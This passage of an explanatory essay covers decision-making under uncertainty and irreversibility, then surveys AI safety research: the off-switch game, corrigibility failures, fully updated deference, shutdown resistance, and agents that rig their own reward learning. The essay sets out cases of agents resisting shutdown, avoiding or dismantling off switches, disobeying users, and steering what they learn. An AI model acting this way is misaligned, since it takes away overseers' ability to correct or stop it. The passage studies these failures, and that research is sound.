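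Which effect is larger therefore depends on the numbers. *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) responds to economists who had argued that the prospect of better information calls for stronger action now. It adapts an existing model of the costs of warming to include uncertainty, learning and irreversibility. For most of the parameter values tried, a society that expects to learn more about the damage should cut emissions less at first than one that expects to learn nothing. This result from a 1990s model doesn't establish how much either society should cut, and the one that expects to learn might still need to cut a great deal.

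### Epstein's condition

Arrow, Fisher and Henry showed that the prospect of learning favours the flexible choice, but only in special cases. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein worked out a more general condition, which depends on the agent's preferences as well as on which choices it can undo.

Suppose Maya has £300 to spend on outings this year and next. Next year she will enjoy only concerts or only climbing, with equal probability, and she has to book that year's outings in January. If she doesn't know which she will enjoy by then, she will split her savings between the two and waste half. If she does know, she can spend all of her savings on the right one. Saving keeps her options open, because she can decide later how to spend the money.

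How much she should save depends on how quickly extra spending loses its value for her. The table gives three possibilities. In each, x is the amount she spends in a year on outings she enjoys, and she maximises the total expected value of the two years.

| Value of spending x | Savings if she won't know her taste | Savings if she will know it |
|---|---|---|
| √x | £100 | £150 |
| log x | £150 | £150 |
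| −1/x | £176 | £150 |

In the first row, knowing her taste makes each pound she saves more useful, so she saves more. In the last row, a year with very little to spend would be terrible for her, so she saves extra if she expects to waste half her savings. Once she expects to know her taste, she no longer needs to save that extra amount. In the middle row, the two effects cancel out.

Someone certain that concerts and climbing each deserve half the weight would save the amounts in the first savings column, whatever Maya is about to find out. So Maya's uncertainty changes how much she saves in the first and last rows, but in opposite directions.

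Epstein's condition, as Gollier and colleagues present it, concerns the value of changing the first choice slightly. Here, this is how much one more pound of savings would add to the value of Maya's best plan for next year. That amount depends on her credence that she will prefer concerts, and one can plot it as a curve:

- If the curve is convex (it bends upwards), better information always leads her to save more.
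- If it is concave (it bends downwards), better information always leads her to save less.
- If it is neither, the answer depends on what kind of information she will get.

If Maya's utility function is √x, an extra pound is worth about 1.4 times as much to her when she knows her taste as when she thinks both tastes are equally likely. If it is −1/x, the extra pound is worth half as much when she knows her taste.

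Many realistic problems fall under the last heading. Ulph and Ulph showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions. Gollier and colleagues studied a narrower problem, in which people consume something that may later prove toxic and the harm grows with the total consumed. Their result depends on people's prudence, which is the tendency to save more when future income becomes riskier. They found that the prospect of scientific progress justifies consuming less now only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. Of Maya's three value functions, only √x meets this requirement.

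*The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (2007) is more favourable to flexibility. It concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, and that Epstein's result applies to more problems than they had thought. But it finds that the effect fails when people are very reluctant to let their consumption vary over time, as Maya is in the last row.

De Lara, in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"*, looked for a general description of the preferences that favour flexibility whatever the source of information. This is difficult because the value of a later choice is always a convex function of the agent's credences, and Epstein's condition compares two such functions. The difference between two convex functions usually curves upward in some places and downward in others. De Lara found conditions under which it curves only one way, and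 showed that they account for many of the results economists had already proved. The conditions are strong, and De Lara concludes that preferences giving the effect for every signal "appear to belong to a restricted class".

The trustee's reasons for waiting still hold, even though it isn't always true that an agent with more to learn should stay more flexible. The trustee has two acts, knows what each is worth under each objective, and can estimate the chance of learning, so a direct calculation gives the answer. Felling the forest also affects the future mainly by removing a later choice, which is the kind of case Arrow, Fisher and Henry had in mind. Today's emissions, by contrast, make later years worse directly, even if the country still has all its options.

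### How many observations are worth waiting for

Even an agent with good reason to wait should eventually stop waiting. In *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026) modelled an agent between two rewards, like an animal between two sources of food. The agent knows the value of one reward and learns about the other through noisy observations that arrive at fixed times. The effort of moving and every moment of delay both reduce its net payoff.

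The agent should delay when the rewards are hard to tell apart and waiting loses little. In one example, the known reward is worth 1 and the agent will get three observations. If it estimates the other reward at 1.90 after two observations, it goes straight to that reward. If the estimate is 1.10, it waits for the third observation, even though it could reach the reward sooner. If the estimate is 0.85, it starts moving towards the known reward but may still turn back.

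The value of each further observation shrinks, because the agent already has a better estimate and the next observation will move it less. If the observations have a standard error of σ, then after j of them the next can improve the expected reward by at most

σ / √(2πj(j + 1))

The improvement is this large only when the agent estimates the two rewards to be exactly equal. When σ is 0.5, the limit is 0.14 after one observation, 0.045 after four and 0.024 after eight.

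In the same example, an agent loses 0.05 by waiting for another observation and at most about 0.025 by going to either reward. The proof generously assumes that an agent that waits can then reach its reward without any loss, so waiting saves at most about 0.025. Even so, waiting can't be worthwhile once the next observation is worth less than 0.05 − 0.025 = 0.025. The agent can therefore ignore every observation after the eighth, and it can work this out before making the first.

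This guarantee requires that observations be equally noisy and arrive at regular intervals, and that the penalty for waiting between them be larger than the penalty incurred in reaching either reward. If the waiting penalty is smaller, the theorem sets no limit, although each observation still helps less than the one before.

If each consultation costs something, a trustee who asks one historian after another should likewise stop eventually, even though every answer still adds a little information.

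### How people treat options that may disappear

*Keeping Doors Open* (Shin and Ariely, 2004) tested whether people give up too much to keep options available. The 157 participants played a computer game with three rooms and a budget of 100 clicks. Each click inside a room paid a random sum averaging 3 cents, while moving to another room used a click and paid nothing. In half the conditions, the doors to the other rooms shrank with every click, and any door ignored for 15 clicks disappeared permanently.

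All the rooms paid the same on average, so the best plan was to choose one and stay there. When doors could vanish, players switched rooms 16.7 times on average and earned 14% less than they would have under that plan. When doors couldn't vanish, they switched 7.5 times and earned 8% less.

The players did not know that the rooms were equally good, so some of this switching may have been sensible exploration. In a second experiment with 105 people, Shin and Ariely therefore told some players that the averages were equal and gave others a practice round. This reduced switching overall, but the threat of losing a door had about as much effect as before. In a third experiment, with 86 people, the threat still increased switching when each move also cost 3 cents.

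The fourth experiment, which had 91 players and rooms that paid different amounts, gave the most informative result. Some players could bring back a vanished door for free, so losing it did them no harm. They still switched 10.4 times on average, compared with 6.1 for players whose doors never vanished. Shin and Ariely conclude that people keep options open more because they dislike losing them than because they want to be flexible later.

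*When to Walk Away* (Ejova, Navarro and Perfors, 2009) replicated the basic effect with nine doors and 300 clicks. Its 32 players switched more when doors could vanish. But they gave up options more readily when some rooms were much better than others, typically keeping one to three doors open, compared with four to six when all the rooms were equally good.

Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, turned the rooms into casinos for 63 students. In a casino with stable payoffs, the students switched 8.9 times on average when rooms could close and 5.5 times when they couldn't. The threat had a larger effect when the students believed that a slot machine would pay less the longer they played it. Neth and colleagues suggest that people may be following a habit that works well where options wear out with use, as a patch of berries does. This would not make switching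 profitable in a game where nothing wears out.

In these errors, people keep too much flexibility. But in the first three of Shin and Ariely's experiments, the rooms were equally good on average, so a player could lose money by switching too often but not by switching too rarely. The results therefore cannot show that people are generally too reluctant to commit. In the investment experiments mentioned earlier, students and traders broadly followed the theory of when to wait. The door games support the narrower conclusion that people overpay for options that are about to disappear, especially when the options are similar.

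Keeping a choice open may also make people less happy with what they chose. *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002) reports an experiment in which 64 Harvard students learned photography, made two prints each, and had to give one away. Some could swap the prints during the next few days, while for others the choice was final. The students who could swap liked the print they had kept less than the others did. Other students, asked to predict how much they would like their prints, did not expect the chance to swap to make any difference. In a later study with art posters, most participants wanted to be able to change their minds.

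Gilbert and Ebert explain this by saying that people find ways to like what they cannot change, but keep judging what they might still return. Unlike someone who gives up an option to avoid temptation, the students had no reason to fear misusing the chance to swap. The study was small, and nobody seems to have directly replicated it. The explanation is related to the theory of cognitive dissonance. *When replication fails* (Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) describes a mostly failed attempt to replicate one of that theory's major experimental designs. Sleegers and colleagues add that this does not disprove the theory, and their attempt did not test the photography result.

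If the effect is real, someone buying a sofa should count it as a disadvantage of being able to return the sofa. The effect matters less to someone trying to find out which objective is right. For example, a trustee who cuts down the forest and later feels at peace with the decision has not learned that A was the right objective.

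## When should an agent protect the sources that could correct it?

The trustee can learn the true objective only through a feedback channel, which is any source that reveals it, such as the founder's diary, a historian or the beneficiaries' complaints. The chance of learning, q, has been fixed so far, but an agent can often change it. For example, the trustee could lower q by dismissing the archivist who is looking for the diary or by no longer opening the beneficiaries' letters.

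### What a feedback channel is worth

Suppose the trustee fells the forest now and can undo the felling next year, at a cost of k, if B turns out to be right. With the archivist at work, felling is worth 1 + 4q − 0.5qk. Without the archivist q is zero, so felling is worth 1. Giving up the channel therefore costs

q × 0.5 × (8 − k)

The 0.5 is the chance that felling was a mistake, and 8 − k is what the trustee saves by undoing it. If q is 0.5, the archivist is worth 2 when undoing the felling is free, 1 when it costs 4, and nothing when it costs 8. A colleague certain of the averaged objective would dismiss the archivist to save any sum. The decision therefore depends on the trustee's uncertainty whenever the archivist costs less than the archivist is worth.

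The same expression gives the value of being able to undo the felling for k. The two values are equal because neither the archivist nor the ability to undo is any use without the other. To correct a mistake, the agent has to both discover it and be able to reverse it.

An irreversible act makes the channel worthless only after the agent has done it. While the forest is still standing, the trustee can wait for the archivist's report. If felling is permanent, the archivist is worth 4q − c before the trustee fells the forest, where q is the chance of learning and c is the loss from waiting. If q and c are both 0.5, the archivist is worth 1.5.

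An agent should treat an act that cuts off all correction as irreversible, even if undoing it would lose little. In the earlier example, the trustee had an even chance of learning and could undo the felling at a loss of 1, so felling now was worth 2.75 and waiting was worth 2.5. But suppose the trustee can learn only from the beneficiaries, and felling would anger them so much that they never spoke to the trustee again. Felling is then worth only 1, and the trustee should wait.

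### The off-switch game

The best-known model of a feedback channel comes from research on artificial agents. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would let a person turn it off. A robot with a fixed goal usually has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In their game, the robot has a proposed action and three options:

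- It can act at once, without giving the person a chance to stop it.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means announcing the action and waiting while the person either allows it or switches the robot off.

As in other assistance games, the robot's objective is to do what is best for the person, but only she knows what the action is worth to her, U. If she is rational, she allows the action when U is at least zero and otherwise stops it. So

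Value of deferring = E[max(U, 0)]

Value of the best choice without deferring = max(E[U], 0)

Deferring is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The gain from deferring is again the value of perfect information, with the person as the adviser. If the founder is alive and knows which objective is right, letting her decide about the forest is worth 5 to the trustee, compared with 1 for felling it without asking.

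Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the averaging result doesn't apply here, because a person reaching for the off switch is evidence about the reward. The robot's incentive depends on that evidence. If lightning were equally likely to stop a good action or a bad one, a robot that expected its action to be worth 10 would lose 5 on average by accepting a 50% chance of being struck.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Russell in which a software assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. The assistant estimates that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If it asks, there is a 60% chance that she will approve, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

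Now suppose the range is −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The assistant should still ask even though it is already 90% sure of the answer, but the gain from asking has dropped from 8 to 0.5. For a range 100 wide, the gain is L²/200, where L is the largest possible loss, so halving that loss cuts the gain to a quarter.

Because confidence weakens an agent's incentive to protect the sources that could correct it, a designer might want to keep the agent less confident than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that extra uncertainty made a robot more willing to defer but less useful. The robot did the most good when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and the loss from extra uncertainty was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

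### When the answer may be wrong

The theorem assumes that the person never gives the wrong answer and that the robot never mishears it. Suppose the assistant receives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether the user wants the hotel or not. In the second hotel case, asking is then worth

40.5 × (1 − ε) − 0.5 × ε = 40.5 − 41ε

If ε is above 0.5/41, or about 1.2%, this is less than 40, so the assistant should book without asking. In the first case, asking is worth 18 − 26ε and remains the better choice until ε reaches about 31%. The assistant can tolerate fewer errors when it is more confident.

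Neth gives several reasons to expect errors. The line may be noisy, and people sometimes lie about what they want, even to themselves.

This is consistent with Good's theorem that free information never hurts, because an agent that defers also gives up the choice. If the assistant could hear the answer and then decide, it would lose nothing by listening. But at an error rate of 2%, it would book the hotel even after hearing "no". There would be an 84% chance that the user really disliked the hotel, in which case booking it would lose her only 5 on average. If the answer was wrong, booking would gain her 45 on average. Overall, booking would be worth about 2.8. Good's theorem therefore gives the assistant a reason to listen to its user, but not a reason to always obey her.

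The kind of error matters too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a person who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake, allowing the action with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

Here a larger β means more mistakes. Someone who barely cares about the hotel might give either answer, while someone who would love it almost never refuses. In the second hotel case, a user whose mistakes follow this pattern could be wrong about 8% of the time overall before the assistant did better by not asking. The 1.2% limit applies to errors that are equally likely whatever the stakes, such as those from a noisy line.

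They also showed that, for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve, the incentive to defer is

σ² × (average responsiveness) − |μ| × (chance of being overruled)

Here μ is the robot's best estimate of U, and σ² is the variance of its beliefs. Responsiveness is how much the person's probability of allowing the action rises as U increases. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool has little doubt about what it should do and would learn almost nothing from the toddler's use of an off switch, so it shouldn't offer one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

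*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a person who gives a robot a series of orders. The robot treats each order as evidence of what she wants, then does whatever is best on average across the objectives it still thinks possible. It obeys every order only if she never makes mistakes. If she does make mistakes, it eventually obeys only her good orders, and she is better off than with a robot that always obeys. In simulations, the more mistakes people made, the more the robot eventually gained by disobeying them, but the longer it took to learn what they wanted.

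Disobedience is therefore sometimes a benefit of learning. This conclusion depends on the robot having an accurate picture of what the person might want and how she makes mistakes.

Neth also objects that an agent may not value learning at all. Good's theorem requires the agent to be certain that it will update its credences correctly, but exact updating can take far too much computation, and any physical system can malfunction. Neth argues that if an agent thinks there is any chance it will update incorrectly, it should refuse free information in some situations. For example, a trustee who often misreads old handwriting and then trusts the misreading may do better not to read the diary.

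These arguments prove that exceptions exist but not how common they are. Neth accepts that an agent might defer most of the time, but replies that one failure could be catastrophic and that people often send misleading signals. In the hotel example, the assistant estimates that the user loses at most 0.5 on average if it doesn't ask, which would be a small loss if the estimate were right. But the off-switch game was supposed to remove the need to give the agent an accurate estimate of what people want, and Neth argues that an agent with a strange enough estimate may ignore them.

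### When the agent's assumptions are wrong

An agent can update its beliefs perfectly and still go wrong if its candidate objectives leave out something that matters. Suppose a driverless car assumes its passenger cares only about speed and comfort. One route is slow and bumpy, another is fast and smooth, and a third is exactly halfway between them on both. The passenger orders the middle route because it passes a friend's house. No weighting of speed and comfort makes that route the single best choice, so the car treats a sensible order as a mistake.

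Milli and colleagues found that a robot obeys too little when its model leaves out something the person cares about, and obeys more when the model includes things the person doesn't care about. They therefore suggest giving robots more complex models and making sure any approximations err on the side of obedience.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much harm a single error can do. (Assistance games developed from CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.) In one game, a robot chooses between a safe route worth 1 and a risky route that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows the risky route's value and can give the robot orders. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the robot value the bad outcome at +54 instead of −50.

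A faulty robot is uncertain about its objective, but all its candidate objectives favour the same mistake. It thinks the risky route is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than the alternative, which is worth 1, so it takes the risky route whatever the person says. The outcome is −50 in 5% of games, which lowers the average by 2.5. Nobody can gain more than 2 in the other games, so the average is negative whatever orders the person gives. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot values being off at 0.

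Carey then considers a robot that the designer has hard-wired to shut down on command. The person can order the safe route and switch off any robot that ignores her, which raises the average to 0.9. But if the faulty robot can take a path on which nobody can reach the switch, it will. The designer could try to prevent this by giving the robot as much reward for being switched off as it would have expected from continuing. The robot would then be indifferent to being switched off, so even the smallest advantage in avoiding the switch would lead it to do so. For example, it might dismantle the switch if it could use the parts for something else.

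This seems to us the most serious objection to relying on uncertainty for control. People want an off switch mainly in case they have made a mistake elsewhere in the design, and the theorem assumes that they haven't.

### When both sides know something

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs operating system version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

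| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell which code it has. She should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The average result is 1.

They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Running legacy code is worth 1 on average. When the assistant asks, the user can infer that the code is modern, so she agrees only on version 2.0, and the average across the cases where it asks is 2.5. The overall average is 1.75. In this example, a perfectly rational user is better off if her perfectly loyal assistant sometimes acts without asking.

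If the assistant could tell her which code it had, it could always defer, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss when the person knows everything relevant that the assistant knows. When the assistant knows everything relevant that the person knows, it never needs to ask.

Between these extremes, giving the user more information can make an assistant defer to her less. In another version of the game, the user's system may be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. If she can see only the first digit, the assistant should always ask. If she can see the full version number, it should ask about one type of code and run the other without asking. The average result rises from 1 to 1.33, so the extra information helps her even though the assistant consults her less.

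Acting without asking is therefore not a failure by the stated payoffs. Garber and colleagues add that the payoffs may not capture everything the person wants, in which case she might still prefer an assistant that asked. Their game also assumes that asking doesn't itself lower the payoff. They note that Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the original result requires this assumption. In the second hotel case, the assistant shouldn't ask if the annoyance of being asked would lower the user's payoff by more than 0.5.

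### Fully updated deference

Even an agent that reads every signal correctly has less reason to defer as it learns. While the trustee's credence p in A is above the threshold, a perfect answer is worth 8(1 − p). If consulting the founder delays the felling and so lowers the payoff by 0.1, the trustee should stop consulting her once p is above 98.75%. The averaging result implies that an agent that is still uncertain but expects no more evidence also has no reason to ask.

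Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this the problem of fully updated deference, and argues that it can affect an agent long before it has finished learning. Suppose a program manages the forest, and the founder is about to switch it off and take over. The program thinks she knows the right objective but would achieve only 80% of what it could if it knew the objective too. Being switched off is therefore worth 0.8 × 5 = 4. Resisting and felling the forest at once is worth 1, so if those are the only options, the program should let her switch it off. But if it can resist, read the diary and then act on the right objective, that is worth 5, so it should resist even though it hasn't learned the objective yet.

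Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger by describing a machine that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, but doesn't know the colour. Once someone tells it the colour, it has no uncertainty left for people to resolve, because it never doubted that they wanted paperclips.

In replies published by Astral Codex Ten, Russell disagreed. He argued that a machine would hold such a view only if its designers had given zero probability to everything else people might want. If the designers left out the true objective but included one that was 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve alone. People might also object to the machine resisting in order to keep observing, so it should ask about that too unless it is sure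 that resisting is harmless. In the forest example, the program should give in if it thinks resisting would harm the founder by more than 1 on average.

Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops learning when it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain. He is concerned that any rule people now know how to write for learning human values would leave the machine's final average over possible values far from what people want. With a perfect rule, the machine would do the right thing, but it still wouldn't let people correct it.

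Astral Codex Ten suggests that the disagreement is about whether a machine could end up with a wrong view of human values that nobody can correct. Both sides seem right given their own assumptions. If the agent's candidate objectives include the true one and it interprets the evidence correctly, it will usually stop deferring only when there is little left to correct. If either condition fails, as with Carey's sign error, it may stop while it is badly wrong. Uncertainty about the objective gives an agent a real but temporary reason to accept correction, and while that reason lasts, people can find mistakes in the agent's design.

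An agent that only watches may also stop learning early. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves that seeing even a perfectly rational person's choice can leave an agent unsure of her objective, because the same action may be best under several objectives. Suppose the founder's best act under objective A is to cut a firebreak, while under objective B cutting a firebreak and clearing dead wood are equally good. If the trustee thinks A and B are equally likely and sees her cut a firebreak, its credence in A rises only to two thirds. If she would cut a firebreak under either objective, watching her do it a hundred times would not help the trustee tell which one she has, and it would have to ask her.

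### A request to stop as evidence

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that some of the case for expecting agents to resist shutdown leaves out what they would learn from being asked to shut down. One target is a 2024 theorem by Elliott Thornley, which shows that, under certain assumptions, an agent will try to stop people pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what will happen if nobody presses it. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake.

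Thorstad replies that a request may change an agent's preferences. For example, a dog may prefer to eat something disgusting it has found in the street, but prefer to drop it when its owner says so. A request to shut down is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may also not want to ignore the request.

Whether a request to stop changes what an agent does depends on the agent's prior credences. Suppose the founder has a 90% chance of telling the trustee to stop if B is right and a 10% chance if A is right. If the trustee starts with 50% credence in A, a request to stop lowers it to 10%. Felling is then worth −6.2, so the trustee willingly stops. If the trustee starts at 99%, the request lowers the credence only to about 92%. Felling is still worth 8.5, so the trustee carries on, as would any trustee who starts above about 88%.

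Thorstad says that people who expect a machine to ignore urgent warnings of catastrophe must show that it would be badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them. This demand is reasonable, since the theorem doesn't establish either. But it may not be hard to meet, because one programming error leaves Carey's robot badly confused about human preferences.

Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose work Thorstad discusses, try to make agents safe to switch off without relying on uncertainty. They train an agent to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long, so that it has no reason to prolong its own operation. Thorstad objects that the agent gives up too much as a result. In a simple game where the agent collects coins, it can finish after two steps or press a button to get three more steps. An ordinary agent presses the button whenever the extra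 time will bring in more coins. An agent trained to be neutral about how long it runs presses it only half the time, however many coins it gives up.

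## What if the agent can influence what it will learn about its objective?

The trustee cannot change what the founder wrote in her diary, but can influence some other sources. Suppose that, under the trust deed, the trustee must pursue whichever objective the beneficiaries vote for next spring, and the vote is equally likely to go either way. Waiting for the vote is worth 5, as the diary was. But if the trustee spends the winter campaigning for objective A, A is certain to win. Felling the forest would then be worth 10, and campaigning takes away 3, which leaves 7. That is more than 5, so the trustee should campaign.

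Now suppose one objective is already right, and an honest vote would show which. A rigged vote would give no evidence about which one is right, so after campaigning the trustee would still have a credence of 0.5 in A. Campaigning and then felling would be worth −2 (1 for felling, minus 3 for the campaign). Waiting for an honest vote is still worth 5, so the trustee should wait. The best choice therefore depends on whether the vote creates the objective or reveals it. A colleague certain of the averaged objective would ignore the vote in both cases and fell the forest now.

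The proof of the averaging result gave each candidate objective a fixed credence. When the vote creates the objective, the campaign changes the chance of ending up with A, so that step of the proof fails. The trustee is now maximising

Value(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) Σᵢ P(i | h) Vᵢ(h)

Here h is a complete history of what the agent does and observes under policy π, and P(i | h) is the probability of objective i at the end of that history. A policy can score well by achieving a lot under a given objective or by leaving the agent with an objective that is easy to satisfy.

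### Choosing which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in artificial agents that act on a reward function while still learning it. In its main example, a child is choosing between banking and medicine and will treat the answer of whichever parent they ask first as final. The banker's reward function is easier to satisfy, so it gives 10 where the doctor's gives 1. The child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions.

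| | Banker's reward function | Doctor's reward function | Reward function the child ends up with | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker's | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor's | 1 |

The child asks the mother, although asking the father is better by 1 under either reward function. It does this knowingly, with no false beliefs about its parents or the penalty. Its objective is to do well by whatever standard it ends up with, and asking the mother best achieves that, so from its own point of view it isn't cheating.

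Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that a learning process should have:

- It is unriggable if the agent's expected final objective is the same under every policy. This is the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by the agent's chance of ending up with each.
- It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent cannot change, so that its experiences matter only as evidence about those facts.

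If the child knows that its parents agree, but not which career they favour, the process is uninfluenceable, because either parent will give the same answer. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the child has an even chance of each career whichever parent it asks. The child can still influence the result, though, because its choice of parent determines its career whenever the parents disagree. If the child knows that the parents disagree and which career each favours, as in the table, the process is riggable.

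Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent that updates its credences correctly cannot expect them to rise or fall on average. For example, the historian's answer is equally likely to move the trustee's credence in A from 0.5 to 0.8 or to 0.2, so the average is still 0.5.

The converse is almost true. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process has the same expected reward function after every history as some uninfluenceable process, though the possible environments may differ, so the two processes have the same best policies. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021) illustrates this with a ghost that has already chosen a career for the child and takes over whichever parent the child asks. The child hears each answer with the same probability as it would from two independent parents, but it is now learning the ghost's opinion.

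This equivalence can fail when the child learns more. If the child reads its mother's diary and learns that she will answer "banker", the process becomes riggable, because the child can guarantee that answer by asking her, while asking the father still leaves the odds even. If the child read the ghost's diary instead, the odds would change by the same amount whichever parent it asked.

### What an unriggable process still allows

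Unlike the child, an agent with an unriggable process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse than another under every candidate reward function. But it may still manipulate what it learns. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it will want the other side to win. Whether or not it swaps them, there is a 50% chance that it will want white to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent should still make the swap, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

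*Rigged reward learning* describes a domestic robot waiting an hour for its owner to set a switch to "tidy" or "cook". If the robot thinks the two settings are equally likely, it can set the switch at random now and start work an hour earlier. This leaves its expected objective unchanged, but the owner no longer chooses the setting.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father nearby and the mother further away. The money is worth 10 to a banker and the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step normally subtracts 0.1 from the reward. They compared an ordinary agent, which accepts the first answer it hears, with one whose objective is whatever the mother would say if asked. They treated the mother's answer as correct.

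| Answers the agents expect | What the ordinary agent does | Score it expects | Its true score | Other agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, then follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

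In the first row, the ordinary agent wastes four steps asking a question whose answer it can already predict. In the second, it avoids asking. Until it asks, it gives the banker's reward function half the weight, so taking the money scores 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, whereas asking would commit it to being a doctor, which scores at most 0.7. In the off-switch game, uncertainty gave an agent a reason to consult people, but here the agent does better by its own measure if it stays uncertain.

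An agent told to follow the instructions someone will put in an envelope in an hour can write them itself. Armstrong and colleagues propose having it follow the instructions that person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, so that it gains nothing by writing its own. This method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. However, Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers may therefore have to give up some opportunities to correct an agent to stop it from steering the corrections.

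An uninfluenceable learning process doesn't protect people from manipulation. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning*, a 2020 summary of the paper, imagines an agent certain that its objective is to make its teacher smile. The agent has nothing left to learn, so it can't rig its learning process, but it still has a reason to drug the teacher.

### Acting on the current estimate

An earlier blog post, *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, argued for unriggable learning, which it called "unbiased". A commenter restated the problem using an assistant that can either give a person heroin or first ask whether they want it. If it gives them heroin, it will see their ecstasy and conclude that giving is worth 5 and asking 7. If it asks, the person will refuse, and it will conclude that giving is worth −1 and asking 1. Asking is worth 2 more than giving under either conclusion, but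 the assistant gives them heroin because it compares the 5 it would assign to giving after giving with the 1 it would assign to asking after asking.

The commenter suggested that the assistant should choose actions using its current estimate of the reward function and update that estimate only after seeing the result. If it thinks the two views are equally likely, then giving is worth 2 and asking is worth 4, so it asks. The reply was that the current estimate also depends on the agent's actions.

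An assistant that follows the suggestion has no reason to choose an act in order to change its estimate, which solves the problem for a single choice. But the assistant may still change the estimate by accident, perhaps by giving someone heroin as an experiment, and then act on the changed estimate.

The suggestion also causes trouble for an agent that plans ahead. Suppose the trustee judges every plan by the present average of A and B, which values felling the forest at 1 and leaving it at 0. After reading the founder's diary, the trustee would fell the forest half the time and leave it half the time. That average values this outcome at only 0.5, so the trustee would refuse to read the diary even if it were free. This is an example of the conflict between current and future values that Armstrong described in 2015.

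The AI researcher Rohin Shah gave a different answer. In an assistance game, one unknown reward function is correct from the start, so the best policy cannot rig the learning process relative to the agent's initial credences. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* discusses this answer and agrees that there is no rigging if the credences concern something truly beyond the agent's influence. But a designer can easily write a rule that only appears to meet this condition, such as "start at 50–50 and update on what the programmer says", which an agent can rig if it can pressure the programmer. Shah accepted that an assistance game is not automatically safe, because the initial credences or the updating rule may be bad in other ways.

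### Choices that change the chooser's values

People also make choices that affect what they will later want. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and change their core preferences. Paul's main real-life example is becoming a parent. Paul also imagines a one-time chance to become a vampire who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends and relatives have already done it, and they tell you it is fabulous.

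Paul argues that you can't make this choice by estimating how good your life as a vampire would be, because you can't know what it would be like and your preferences may change once you find out. Paul suggests asking instead whether you want to discover what the new life and its new preferences would be like, a discovery Paul calls revelation.

The main criticism is that people can know how good an experience will be without knowing what it is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes an example by Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, in which everyone who looks into a mystery box enjoys it but nobody can describe what they saw, and it seems reasonable to look. Paul replies that people making a choice like parenthood want to base it on what their own life would be like, which they can't learn from other people's ratings. That may explain why the choice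 feels difficult, but it doesn't make the ratings useless. Wanting revelation is also a poor guide by itself, since going blind would be a revelation too.

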